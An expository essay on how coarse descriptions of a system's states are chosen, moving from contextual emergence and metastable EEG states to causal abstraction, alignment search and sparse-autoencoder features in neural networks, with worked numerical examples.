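Atmanspacher and beim Graben (2007), in *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics*, use a related requirement to decide when a mental state is well defined. They call the relation between two levels of description contextual emergence when the lower level supplies necessary but not sufficient conditions for the higher one. A complete theory of neurons would not be enough to determine which coarse variables to use. The context has to supply a further criterion, and they propose stability.

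Atmanspacher and beim Graben start by dividing the possible mental states into categories, for example awake and asleep. All the neural states that accompany one category form a group, so the neural states are partitioned too. As the brain's activity changes, it moves from group to group and produces a sequence of labels. Atmanspacher and beim Graben count the mental states as well defined only if the rules of this sequence are stable, meaning that a slight change in the neural dynamics would not change the kind of dynamics. They identify two stable forms. In one, the labels stay fixed or repeat in a cycle, as waking and sleep do if the time step is chosen suitably. In the other, every label can eventually lead to every other and the influence of the distant past fades. They expect the second form when mental states are finely classified by the content of experience.

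For the second form they want a generating partition, which is one where the complete sequence of labels, past and future, belongs to exactly one microstate. A single label may cover infinitely many microstates, but a long enough sequence of labels narrows them down as far as one likes.

The difference appears in a simple system whose state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the number doubles and loses any whole part, so 0.6 doubles to 1.2 and becomes 0.2. One way to label the state is "low" below 1/2 and "high" above it. Another is "inner" between 1/4 and 3/4 and "outer" elsewhere.

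| Successive states | Low or high | Inner or outer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | low, high, low, low, high | inner, inner, outer, inner, outer |
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | high, low, high, high, low | inner, inner, outer, inner, outer |

The low and high labels are the binary digits of the starting number, so the full sequence identifies it and the partition is generating. The inner and outer labels never distinguish a number from its mirror image about 1/2, such as 0.3 from 0.7, however long the record. Low and high labels can be translated into inner and outer ones, since a state is "inner" whenever its low-or-high label differs from the next one, but the reverse translation is impossible.

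Atmanspacher and beim Graben call two partitions compatible if they allow the same distinctions between microstates, ignoring exceptions of probability zero, and incompatible otherwise. In the extreme case, the two partitions share no distinctions. If a system consists of two independent parts, for example, one description may follow only the first part and another only the second. Both can be accurate, but a record of one gives no information about the other. Atmanspacher and beim Graben suggest that psychology may be fragmented because its schools use incompatible descriptions. The schools have chosen their categories without regard to the neural dynamics, and a partition chosen that way is unlikely to be generating.

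The argument has gaps. Atmanspacher and beim Graben note that systems which settle into a fixed point or a cycle have no generating partitions, so their treatment of waking and sleep as a cycle is stable but gets no support from the result about compatibility. They also concede that generating partitions are known explicitly for very few systems. The theorems they rely on cover a well-behaved class of chaotic systems, and the brain may not belong to that class.

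Generating partitions and lumpable ones also serve different purposes. The number of balls in an urn is a good coarse variable because it follows a rule of its own, although it permanently loses information about which balls they are. The low and high labels lose nothing in the long run, but they are not informationally closed. If the starting number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the labels form a sequence of coin tosses, even though the exact number determines every label in advance. A generating partition is the right choice for translating between several descriptions of one system, but it is not needed for predicting the next coarse state.

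### Finding long-lived states in a recording

Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann (2009), in *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics*, developed a procedure for applying the general idea to data. They knew of no general algorithm for finding memoryless partitions, so they looked for a special case, metastable states, which are regions of the state space where a system stays for a long time before moving to another. Long stays make the coarse process almost memoryless, because how the system entered a region has little effect on when it leaves.

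The procedure first cuts the state space into small cells. It finds the direction in which the data points vary most, splits them at the median along that direction and repeats this for each half. After *b* rounds there are 2ᵇ cells with nearly equal numbers of points, and the cells are smallest where the system spends most of its time.

Next it counts how often the system moves from each cell to every other cell in one time step. Allefeld and colleagues add the counts in both directions, as if they had also played the recording backwards, and divide by the totals to get a matrix of transition probabilities. They justify combining the directions by saying that a tendency to stay in a region does not depend on the direction of time. Combining them also makes the mathematics easier, because all the matrix's eigenvalues are then real.

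The number of eigenvalues close to 1 is the number of regions, *q*, that hold the system for a long time. The largest eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to the long-run distribution. Each of the others is the factor by which a certain departure from that distribution shrinks in one step. If there are two regions and the system leaves either with probability 0.01 per step, an excess of probability in one region is multiplied by 0.98 each step, so the second eigenvalue is 0.98. The eigenvectors for the *q* eigenvalues close to 1 give each cell a position in a space of *q* − 1 dimensions. For *q* = 3, the cells lie roughly in a triangle, with the cells of each long-lived region near one of its corners. The procedure assigns every cell to the nearest corner.

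What counts as close to 1 depends on the length of the time step, so the number of states is chosen from ratios. Each eigenvalue λₖ becomes a timescale, and the procedure compares successive timescales:

*T*(*k*) = −1 / ln |λₖ|,  *F*(*k*) = *T*(*k*) / *T*(*k* + 1)

An eigenvalue of 0.98 corresponds to a timescale of about 49 steps and one of 0.5 to about 1.4, a ratio of 34. The number of states is the *k* with the largest ratio, excluding *k* = 1, which would put everything in one group. A longer time step changes all the timescales by the same factor, so the ratios stay the same.

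Allefeld and colleagues tried this on a simulated point that moves randomly among four wells arranged in a square and crosses between them more easily along one axis than the other. Using a million time steps and 4,096 cells, the procedure found a ratio of 5.02 for four states and 4.55 for two. The four states matched the wells. Each of the two states combined a pair of wells between which the point crossed easily, so these states were also long-lived, but on a longer timescale.

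The procedure only finds states that last. In the Land of Oz, the three eigenvalues are 1, 1/4 and −1/4. The last two have the same size, so the ratio for two states is 1, and the timescales would not show that rain and snow can be merged exactly. The states "sun" and "bad weather" are simple and self-contained, but they are not metastable because sunny weather never lasts two days.

### The EEG result

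The real data came from one patient with petit-mal epilepsy, who had frequent seizures and was unresponsive for several seconds during each. An electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded voltages from 19 electrodes on the scalp 250 times a second. The recording lasted 89 minutes, of which 71 (1,064,435 time points) were free of artefacts. Allefeld and colleagues expected two states, mentally present and mentally absent.

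They first treated the 19 voltages as the microstate and divided the points among 32,768 cells. The best number of states was three, with a ratio of 2.15. One state covered about 99% of the points. During seizures the system switched rapidly among all three, following the large swings in voltage, so the states tracked the phase of the seizure oscillation rather than the seizure as a lasting condition.

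Over short periods, the 19 voltages move roughly along an ellipse, and the direction and length of its longer axis change much more slowly than the voltages. When Allefeld and colleagues then used this axis as the microstate instead, the best number of states was two, and the ratio rose to 4.23. One state covered 98% of the points and corresponded to normal EEG. The other corresponded to seizures, apart from short returns to the first state.

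The method therefore found the two states from the dynamics without training labels, but it still depended on human choices. Allefeld and colleagues designed the second description after seeing what was wrong with the first, and they knew how many states they hoped to find. When they removed the length of the axis and kept only its direction, the largest ratio was 1.21 and the two states were no longer clearly identifiable. The distinction depended mainly on the strength of the oscillation, which a simple threshold might also have detected. The transition estimates also relied on little data, since with the raw voltages each cell held only 32 or 33 points. A single patient whose seizures are plain to see in the recording is an easy case. The study shows that the method can work on brain data, but it is weak evidence that moods or thoughts would appear as metastable states.

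### Keeping the direction of time

Adding forward and backward transitions together removes any sign of whether the system tends to cycle in a particular direction. This does little harm for long-lived states, but if a process consists of recurring stages, their order may be its most important feature. Chakraborty's four-state chain shows how completely merging states can hide such an order.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
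|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In the long run, a net probability of about 0.048 per step flows around the cycle 1 → 2 → 4 → 3 → 1. Merging 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 satisfies the lumpability condition exactly, since every state has probability 0.5 of moving to the other group. The resulting two-state chain looks the same forwards and backwards. This is true of any chain with two groups, because in the long run the system must cross from the first to the second as often as it crosses back.

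Choosing the merger that keeps the most irreversibility gives a different answer. A net flow around a cycle needs at least three groups, so in this chain we can merge only one pair. Merging two neighbours on the cycle, such as 1 and 2, keeps the whole net flow of 0.048, while merging two opposite states, 1 with 4 or 2 with 3, cancels it. But none of the six possible mergers is lumpable. States 1 and 2, for instance, move to 3 with different probabilities, 0.5 and 0. In this example a coarse description can follow exact transition rules of its own or show the direction of the cycle, but not both.

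### What carries over to transformers

One might treat a transformer's dynamics as either the passage of activations through its layers or the growth of the text token by token. Each layer has its own weights, so a single table of transition probabilities does not describe the passage through the layers. Text generation fits the framework better because the same network runs at every step.

The full state in that case is the whole text so far, or equivalently the KV cache together with the latest token. Each step adds one sampled token to the text, and the probabilities for that token depend only on the current state, so generation is a Markov chain. But until the text reaches the limit of the context window, it gets longer at every step and never returns to an earlier state. The procedure for EEG data depends on frequent returns to the same cells, which don't happen at this level of description.

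Clustering the vectors at the latest position produces states that recur, but each cluster groups many different texts, which may not all lead to the same next cluster. For example, two conversations might reach nearly the same vector at the end of a sentence, although only one began with an instruction to switch to French after the third paragraph. That instruction remains in the KV cache and can affect later tokens whether or not the current cluster reflects it.

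The exact vectors do not have this problem in principle, because Nikolaou and colleagues showed that they almost surely identify the prompt. A description that keeps the exact vector is therefore closed, but only because it merges nothing. A partition with a single group is also closed, since its next label is always the same. Closure is informative only for descriptions between these two extremes, where one has to test for it.

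One test checks whether earlier cluster labels improve the prediction of the next label once the present label is known. Atay and colleagues prove that earlier labels can't add more information about the next label than the full present state would. So if earlier labels help, the clusters must omit relevant detail. But clusters can also omit relevant detail when earlier labels don't help, as in the four-state chain that imitates a coin. A Markov model fitted to cluster labels could pass every test of memory while the activations within a cluster still determine where the network goes next. The same applies to a switching model, which gives each cluster its own rule for how the vector moves. One also has to test whether the activations, including those at earlier positions, predict the next label better than the labels alone.

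The taxi experiments by Vafa and colleagues can be read as a test of this kind, with the true intersection and destination as the coarse state. The random-walk model passed their compression test on single next turns but failed it for half of the states on longer continuations. If the model had predicted the same next turns after every route to a given state, it would also have predicted the same longer sequences, because these are built one turn at a time. So its next-turn predictions must have differed after some routes that the single-turn test did not cover.

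The difference between strong and weak lumpability also matters in practice for language models, because the prompts in a study act as the starting distribution. A partition may look memoryless on ordinary text only because some combinations of cluster and context rarely occur. Unusual prompts, or activations altered by steering, can make those combinations common, and transition probabilities estimated on ordinary text would then give wrong predictions.

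## Sameness by effect under intervention

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Researchers using it test coarse states by intervening on the network instead of relying on statistics from ordinary prompts. They replace part of one activation pattern with part of another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Two patterns count as the same coarse state if they correspond to the same value in the algorithm and exchanging them does not change the network's answers.

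### Swapping activations between two runs

Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. Correct totals can't confirm this, because a network that adds the last two numbers first produces the same totals. We can distinguish the two with an interchange intervention. We run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then copy some activations from the source run into the base run and let the rest of the computation continue.

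Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 1. The proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. Its intermediate sum is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so replacing 3 with 9 in the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12. One network has a neuron for the sum of the first two numbers and another for the third number. Copying the first neuron's value from the source run into the base run gives 12. A second network has a neuron for the first number and another for the sum of the last two. Copying its first neuron's value gives 4 + 5 = 9, copying its second gives 1 + 6 = 7, and copying both gives 10, the source's own total. The algorithm therefore describes only the first network, although both always add correctly.

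### From activation patterns to variables

In the addition example, each intermediate quantity has its own neuron. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network in which several activation patterns represent the same value. The network receives two pairs of binary inputs and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the inputs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, "first pair equal" and "second pair equal", and outputs "true" when they have the same value.

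The first two neurons of the network compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are 0 when the first two inputs are equal, and otherwise one of them is 1. The next two neurons do the same for the second pair of inputs. Later layers use only the sum of each pair of neurons. The final output is 0, which stands for "true", when the two sums are equal.

To compare the network with the algorithm, we assign each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons and a function that turns their activations into a value. Here "first pair equal" is assigned the first two neurons and is true when their activations match. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that such abstractions combine three operations: leaving variables out, merging variables and merging values. The example uses all three. It leaves out the second hidden layer, merges two neurons into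 one variable, and merges the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the value "unequal". Grouping by distance would give a different result, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart but each is only 1 away from (0, 0), which means "equal".

Let τ be the resulting map from network to algorithm, *N*(*x*, *i*) the activations when the network runs on input *x* with intervention *i*, and *A* the corresponding values in the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

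τ(*N*(*x*, *i*)) = *A*(τ(*x*), τ(*i*))

for every input and every intervention that the map covers. Intervening on the network and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then intervening on the algorithm. Lumpability makes a similar demand of a system left to itself, whereas this equation must also hold after someone has altered the state. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find an equation of this form behind many published versions of the idea, but no consensus on which version suits which situation.

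The next table shows how one interchange intervention affects the network. The intervention copies the values of the first two neurons from the source run into the base run.

| Run | First-layer activations | First pair equal | Second pair equal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, input 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | true | false | false |
| Source, input 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | false | true | false |
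| Base after the swap | 1, 0, 0, 1 | false | false | true |

Both ordinary runs output "false", but the swap produces "true", as the algorithm predicts. A source input that starts with 0, 1 instead of 1, 0 would put (0, 1) in the first two neurons and give the same answer, so the two patterns are interchangeable.

The map doesn't have to cover every conceivable pattern. For example, no input sets the first two neurons to (1, 1). If a researcher forced them to these values while the second pair was equal, the network would output "false", as though the first pair were unequal, even though the two activations match. Interchange interventions avoid this problem within each group of neurons because they copy only values that some input produces, but they can still create new combinations across groups.

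### Learned alignments

An algorithm rarely matches a trained network perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates IIA with a two-neuron network that computes AND, which is true only when both inputs are 1. The network outputs "true" when the values of its two neurons sum to more than 1.8.

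| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

If the first neuron represents the first input, then copying its value from the source 1, 1 into the base 0, 1 should change the answer to "true". But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false". The other 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source all give the predicted answer, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 0.94. A hypothesis can therefore score close to 1 even if it locates a variable in the wrong place.

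The neurons' values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives two new coordinates, one for each input. If we swap the first coordinate and then convert back to neuron values, the base pattern becomes (0.60, 1.28) and the network outputs "true". All 16 swaps now succeed, so the network already encoded the variable, but spread it over both neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations by training. It leaves the network and the algorithm unchanged and adjusts only a rotation *R*. With *b* and *s* as the base and source patterns, the altered pattern is

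*b*′ = *R*⁻¹(*P*₀*Rb* + *P*₁*Rs*).

*P*₁ keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and *P*₀ keeps the others. Training adjusts *R* until the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, a larger version of the task with four binary inputs. In the first layer, with 16 neurons, DAS found the two equality variables with an IIA of 1.00. The best score from a search over groups of individual neurons was 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected by chance. By the third layer, the IIA from DAS had fallen to chance. An alternative algorithm, in which the network stores the first object, scored near 0.50 in every layer.

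A second experiment shows that a perfect score doesn't establish that a description has the right grain. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. DAS located a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation within the same coordinates split this variable into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 0.98, so the model had stored the pair of words there rather than their relation. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the first test couldn't distinguish the pair from the relation. The same attempt to split the other network's equality variable scored only about 0.51, so that variable does seem to represent equality itself.

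Researchers still use the method on current kinds of model. For instance, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to argue that a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

### Many accounts of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such criteria single out one account. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidate accounts. Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

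One of their searches looked for circuits first and then for ways to interpret them. They listed every circuit, meaning a subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. Of these, 85 still gave every answer correctly. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate whose value follows from the gates before it. They found 535.8 such readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

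One neuron can have several readings. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A boundary between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a boundary between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Either reading is valid if we can also find consistent readings for the later neurons.

The other search started from the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates, tried placing the gates in different groups of neurons, and tested each placement with interchange interventions. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

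Some of this variety doesn't affect which patterns count as the same state. For example, two circuits may differ only in a neuron that is redundant in one of them. The choice between OR and AND does affect it. OR groups the values 1 and 2 into one state and makes 0 another, while AND groups 0 and 1 together, so a criterion that permits both readings doesn't determine the partition.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of accounts, but adding gates beyond four made no further significant difference.

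It is unclear how far these counts apply to language models, which Méloux and colleagues could not search in this way. They did train a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, but that result concerns circuits, not interchange interventions.

### An alignment map without limits

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to separate the variables. Some features may have a curved arrangement, and the definition of abstraction does not require straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allow the alignment map to be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task, as long as the tests use only values that some input can produce.

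The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activation patterns in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one pattern that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is that every pattern belongs to only one input. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this holds with probability one for the last-position vectors of standard transformers. It allows a sufficiently complicated map to identify the input and write the algorithm's variables into separate coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map can turn the new combination into some pattern that leads to the required output. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, so the score gives no information about how the network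 works.

Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that training can find such maps in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The models came from Pythia, a family of models of different sizes with saved copies from many stages of training.

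With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even in models whose weights were still random. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the algorithm could still be aligned with them. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once this model was fully trained.

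The flexible maps also removed differences between layers. In a network that compared pairs of objects, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first, as they had for Geiger, Wu and colleagues. With non-linear maps, nearly all the swaps worked in every layer. So the earlier conclusion that the equality variables were in the first layer depends on using a rotation to look for them.

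The philosophy of computation has a similar problem. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, under early theories a physical system implements a computation if some mapping links the states of one to the states of the other. Critics responded with triviality arguments, claiming that such mappings are so easy to find that the condition excludes almost nothing. Adding interventions was supposed to make the condition stricter, but the theorem shows that this doesn't help if the mapping is unrestricted.

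### Restricting the map

One possible response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. Linear maps could not be aligned with the random language models as flexible maps could, and their scores followed the largest model's progress on the task much more closely. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that these results make linear maps intuitively attractive, but they found no principled reason to require them. Researchers who used probes faced the same problem. A powerful probe can learn a label itself instead of finding it in the network's states, and they never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

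More than one map may fit, even among simple maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment between a given network and algorithm need not be unique. It uses linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector, which at least prevents them from magnifying tiny differences.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows with a thought experiment that simple maps can also give a false result. A language model outputs "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. An added neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The neuron's value is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, while the direction that controls the verb has strength −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones.

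In these two coordinates, "The man next to the counter" is (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" is (1, −0.5). If a map takes the direction halfway between the two axes as its feature, replacing the man's value along this direction with the woman's adds 1 to both coordinates and gives (0, 0.5). The verb changes from "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose it. The two sentences differ only in the first coordinate, a neuron with no effect on the output, but the replacement also changes the second coordinate, which does affect the verb.

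The model's ordinary behaviour refutes this account, because the model continues the sentence about the woman with "is". But ordinary behaviour would not refute a false account that agreed with the model on all unaltered inputs. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS found spurious features of this kind in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Passing the swap test is therefore necessary for a correct account but not sufficient, even with simple maps.

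Lorenz and Tull instead restrict the steps of the algorithm. They propose a stronger form of abstraction in which each mechanism of the algorithm must match its own part of the network, in addition to the final answers being right under intervention. They leave open how often real cases meet this condition. Méloux and colleagues had already required each gate to follow from the gates before it when they interpreted circuits, and hundreds of interpretations per circuit remained. They tested this only on ordinary inputs, so combining it with interventions might exclude more interpretations.

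### Testing the map on new inputs

Another reply is to judge an alignment by whether it works on inputs that weren't used to find it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited sample or will work on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. This suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable.

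The choice of new inputs matters because the perfect scores on random models also came from sentences outside the training set, though the names in them had appeared in training. A random split of one collection of sentences would not have exposed the problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think that questions about which mappings to allow are best approached through generalisation and prediction. A map that finds the same variable with new names, new sentence forms and new kinds of swap is much harder to explain as a lookup table. Good generalisation still doesn't rule out a parasite feature, since a gender neuron and a direction for verb number could both respond correctly to new sentences.

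### When an intervention is well defined

All these tests assume that we know what it means to change one variable and leave the others alone. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example where this depends on the choice of variables. Their algorithm for comparing two pairs uses the variables "first pair equal" and "second pair equal". We can also describe it with "first pair equal" and "pairs alike", where the answer copies "pairs alike". Neither description loses information, because each set of variables determines the other.

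Changing "first pair equal" has different effects in the two descriptions. It changes the answer if we hold "second pair equal" fixed, but not if we hold "pairs alike" fixed. The variable has the same value in both descriptions on every ordinary input, so its name and value do not determine which intervention we mean unless we also say what stays fixed.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) studies a more general form of the problem. Suppose a scientist claims that *A* causes *B*, so intervening on *B* should leave *A* unchanged. A colleague does something that sets *B* to 5, but *A* changes as well. The scientist replies that the colleague must have intervened on both. If only actions that leave *A* unchanged count as interventions on *B*, no experiment can refute the claim.

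They prove that a set of plausible requirements for matching actions to interventions always leads to this kind of circularity, so that any model that fits the ordinary observations passes every test. They describe five ways to avoid the circularity, each of which gives up something that seemed desirable. A causal model can therefore be proved wrong only relative to a prior decision about which actions count as which interventions.

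A researcher who intervenes on a neural network knows exactly how the activations were altered, but may not know whether this changed "first pair equal" and nothing else. Alignment search comes close to the scientist's mistake, because training selects the map whose swaps produce the predicted answers. A swap that fails during training changes the map rather than counting against the algorithm. The test becomes informative only if the researcher fixes the map and then applies it to swaps that could still fail.

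Changing a representation too much can make an intervention on it lose its meaning. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) starts with a known abstraction, in which each variable has its own block of coordinates, and examines which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve it. In the network with four binary inputs, exchanging the first two neurons would preserve the abstraction because both belong to the same variable, but mixing the second neuron with the third would damage it, because an intervention on either new coordinate could then affect both pairs.

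### Accepting several explanations

Another option is the pragmatic view, mentioned by Méloux and colleagues, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique and is good if it helps us predict or control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison fits the two descriptions of the pair-comparing algorithm, since each can be translated into the other without loss. It doesn't obviously fit the OR and AND readings of a neuron, because we can know that the value is above the first boundary without knowing whether it is above the second.

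Whether several accounts are acceptable depends on what they are for. The mixed direction in the grammar example would be good enough for someone who only wants to change "is" to "are", but it would mislead someone using it to find out what determines the verb in an ordinary sentence, where gender has no influence on the verb.

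## How interpretability methods choose the features that describe a state

An interchange intervention tests variables that someone has already proposed. When a layer has thousands of activations, researchers usually find these variables with a general-purpose method that picks features by a numerical criterion, such as variance or accuracy. The criterion determines which differences between activation patterns the description keeps, and it may ignore differences that the network uses.

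Even a layer with two neurons can show how much the criteria differ in the features they select. Suppose the layer produces the four patterns below equally often, and the rest of the network outputs "yes" whenever the second activation is positive. The first activation depends on the language of the input and has no effect on the output.

| Pattern | First activation | Second activation | Language | Answer |
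|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | English | yes |
| B | 10 | −1 | English | no |
| C | −10 | 1 | French | yes |
| D | −10 | −1 | French | no |

### Variance, labels and averages

Principal component analysis (PCA) selects directions by variance. It finds the direction along which the patterns vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Like the criterion Mele and colleagues used to choose neurons, it needs no labels. In the example, the variance is 100 along the first neuron and 1 along the second, so the first principal component is the first neuron, which accounts for about 99% of the total variance. If we keep only that component, A merges with B and C merges with D. Each group contains one "yes" and one "no", so the description preserves about 99% of the variance but gives no information about the answer.

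A low-variance direction can still decide the output because later weights may amplify it. Variance, like distance, also depends on the scale of each neuron. If we multiplied the second activation by 20 and divided its outgoing weight by 20 to compensate, its variance would rise to 400, and PCA would keep it instead of the first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares probes trained on the full activations, on the activations without the first principal component, and on that component alone. This comparison can reveal when keeping only the first component loses a direction that decides the output. In the original example, probes for the answer would reach accuracies of 100%, 100% and 50%.

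A probe selects the direction that best predicts a label chosen by the researcher. For an activation pattern *h*, it typically computes the probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))),

and training adjusts the direction *w* and the offset *b* to make *p* high for positive examples and low for negative ones. A probe for the answer would find the second neuron and merge A with C, while a probe for the language would find the first and merge A with B. Both would be perfectly accurate, although the language has no effect on the output. The method also discards every distinction for which nobody supplied a label.

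The difference-of-means method also uses labels, but requires no training. It averages the patterns of the positive examples and subtracts the average of the negative ones. In the example, the averages are (0, 1) for "yes" and (0, −1) for "no", so the difference is (0, 2), which points along the second neuron.

The difference of means works less well if the sample is unbalanced. Suppose the "yes" patterns include three examples of A for each C, and the "no" patterns include three of D for each B. The averages are now (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and their difference is (10, 2), which is mostly the language direction. Pattern B has a strength of 98 along it and C has −98, so both are misclassified. A probe trained on the same sample could still find the second neuron, which separates the two answers without error. The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two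 sets, even properties that are only correlated with the label.

### Sparse autoencoders

SAEs don't need labels and can find many features at once. An SAE with *m* features turns an activation pattern *h* into a list of strengths *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ and then rebuilds the pattern from them:

*z* = σ(*W*(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each row of the matrix *W* detects one feature, and *b* and *c* are learned offsets. The function σ sets negative values to zero, or in some versions sets all values below a learned threshold to zero. Feature *i* contributes the direction *d*ᵢ to the reconstruction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe an SAE as a set of probes without known labels. They take *d*ᵢ as the feature's representation, rather than the row of *W* that detects it, because a good detector of one signal may also reflect others.

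Training minimises the average of

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ × (number of active features).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and λ is the penalty for each active feature. An SAE therefore keeps a feature if it reduces the squared error by more than λ, whether or not the network uses that feature. Suppose an SAE has a separate feature for each of the two neurons in the example. With only the first feature active, the squared error is 1. Activating the second feature removes this error but adds a penalty of λ. If λ is greater than 1, the total is lower without the second feature, so the SAE leaves it out and loses the answer, as PCA does.

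Sparse autoencoders differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes the main versions. An older version penalizes the sum of the features' strengths, which limits the number of active features but also makes their strengths too small. TopK keeps the *K* strongest features for every pattern. BatchTopK sets one limit for a whole batch of patterns, so some patterns can have more active features than others.

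### How dictionary size and sparsity set the grain

If we record only which features are active, a dictionary of 1,000 features with two active at a time allows 499,500 different descriptions. Allowing three active features raises this to about 166 million, and enlarging the dictionary to 10,000 features with two active raises it to about 50 million. Increasing either number can therefore make the description finer. But researchers train the larger dictionary from scratch, so the groups of states it defines need not subdivide those of the smaller one.

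Using more features doesn't always give a better description of a state. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a dictionary with fewer features than there are concepts must either omit some concepts or combine several in one feature, while a dictionary with too many has some features that never become active or several that stand for the same concept. The number of features active at once, *K*, can also be too high. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features, where TopK recovered 98.4% of them with *K* = 20 but only 23.4% with *K* = 50. A high *K* probably lets training reconstruct the data from mixtures of features without separating them.

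Zhang and Wang found an example of excessive detail in an SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on a small Pythia model. One feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens in the test text and the second on 57, with only seven tokens in common. When the researchers added each feature's direction to the activations for 18 other prompts, both usually made the same target word more likely, by similar amounts. They also changed the output in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. The list of active features therefore separates activation patterns by grammatical context, even though the two features have much the same effect downstream.

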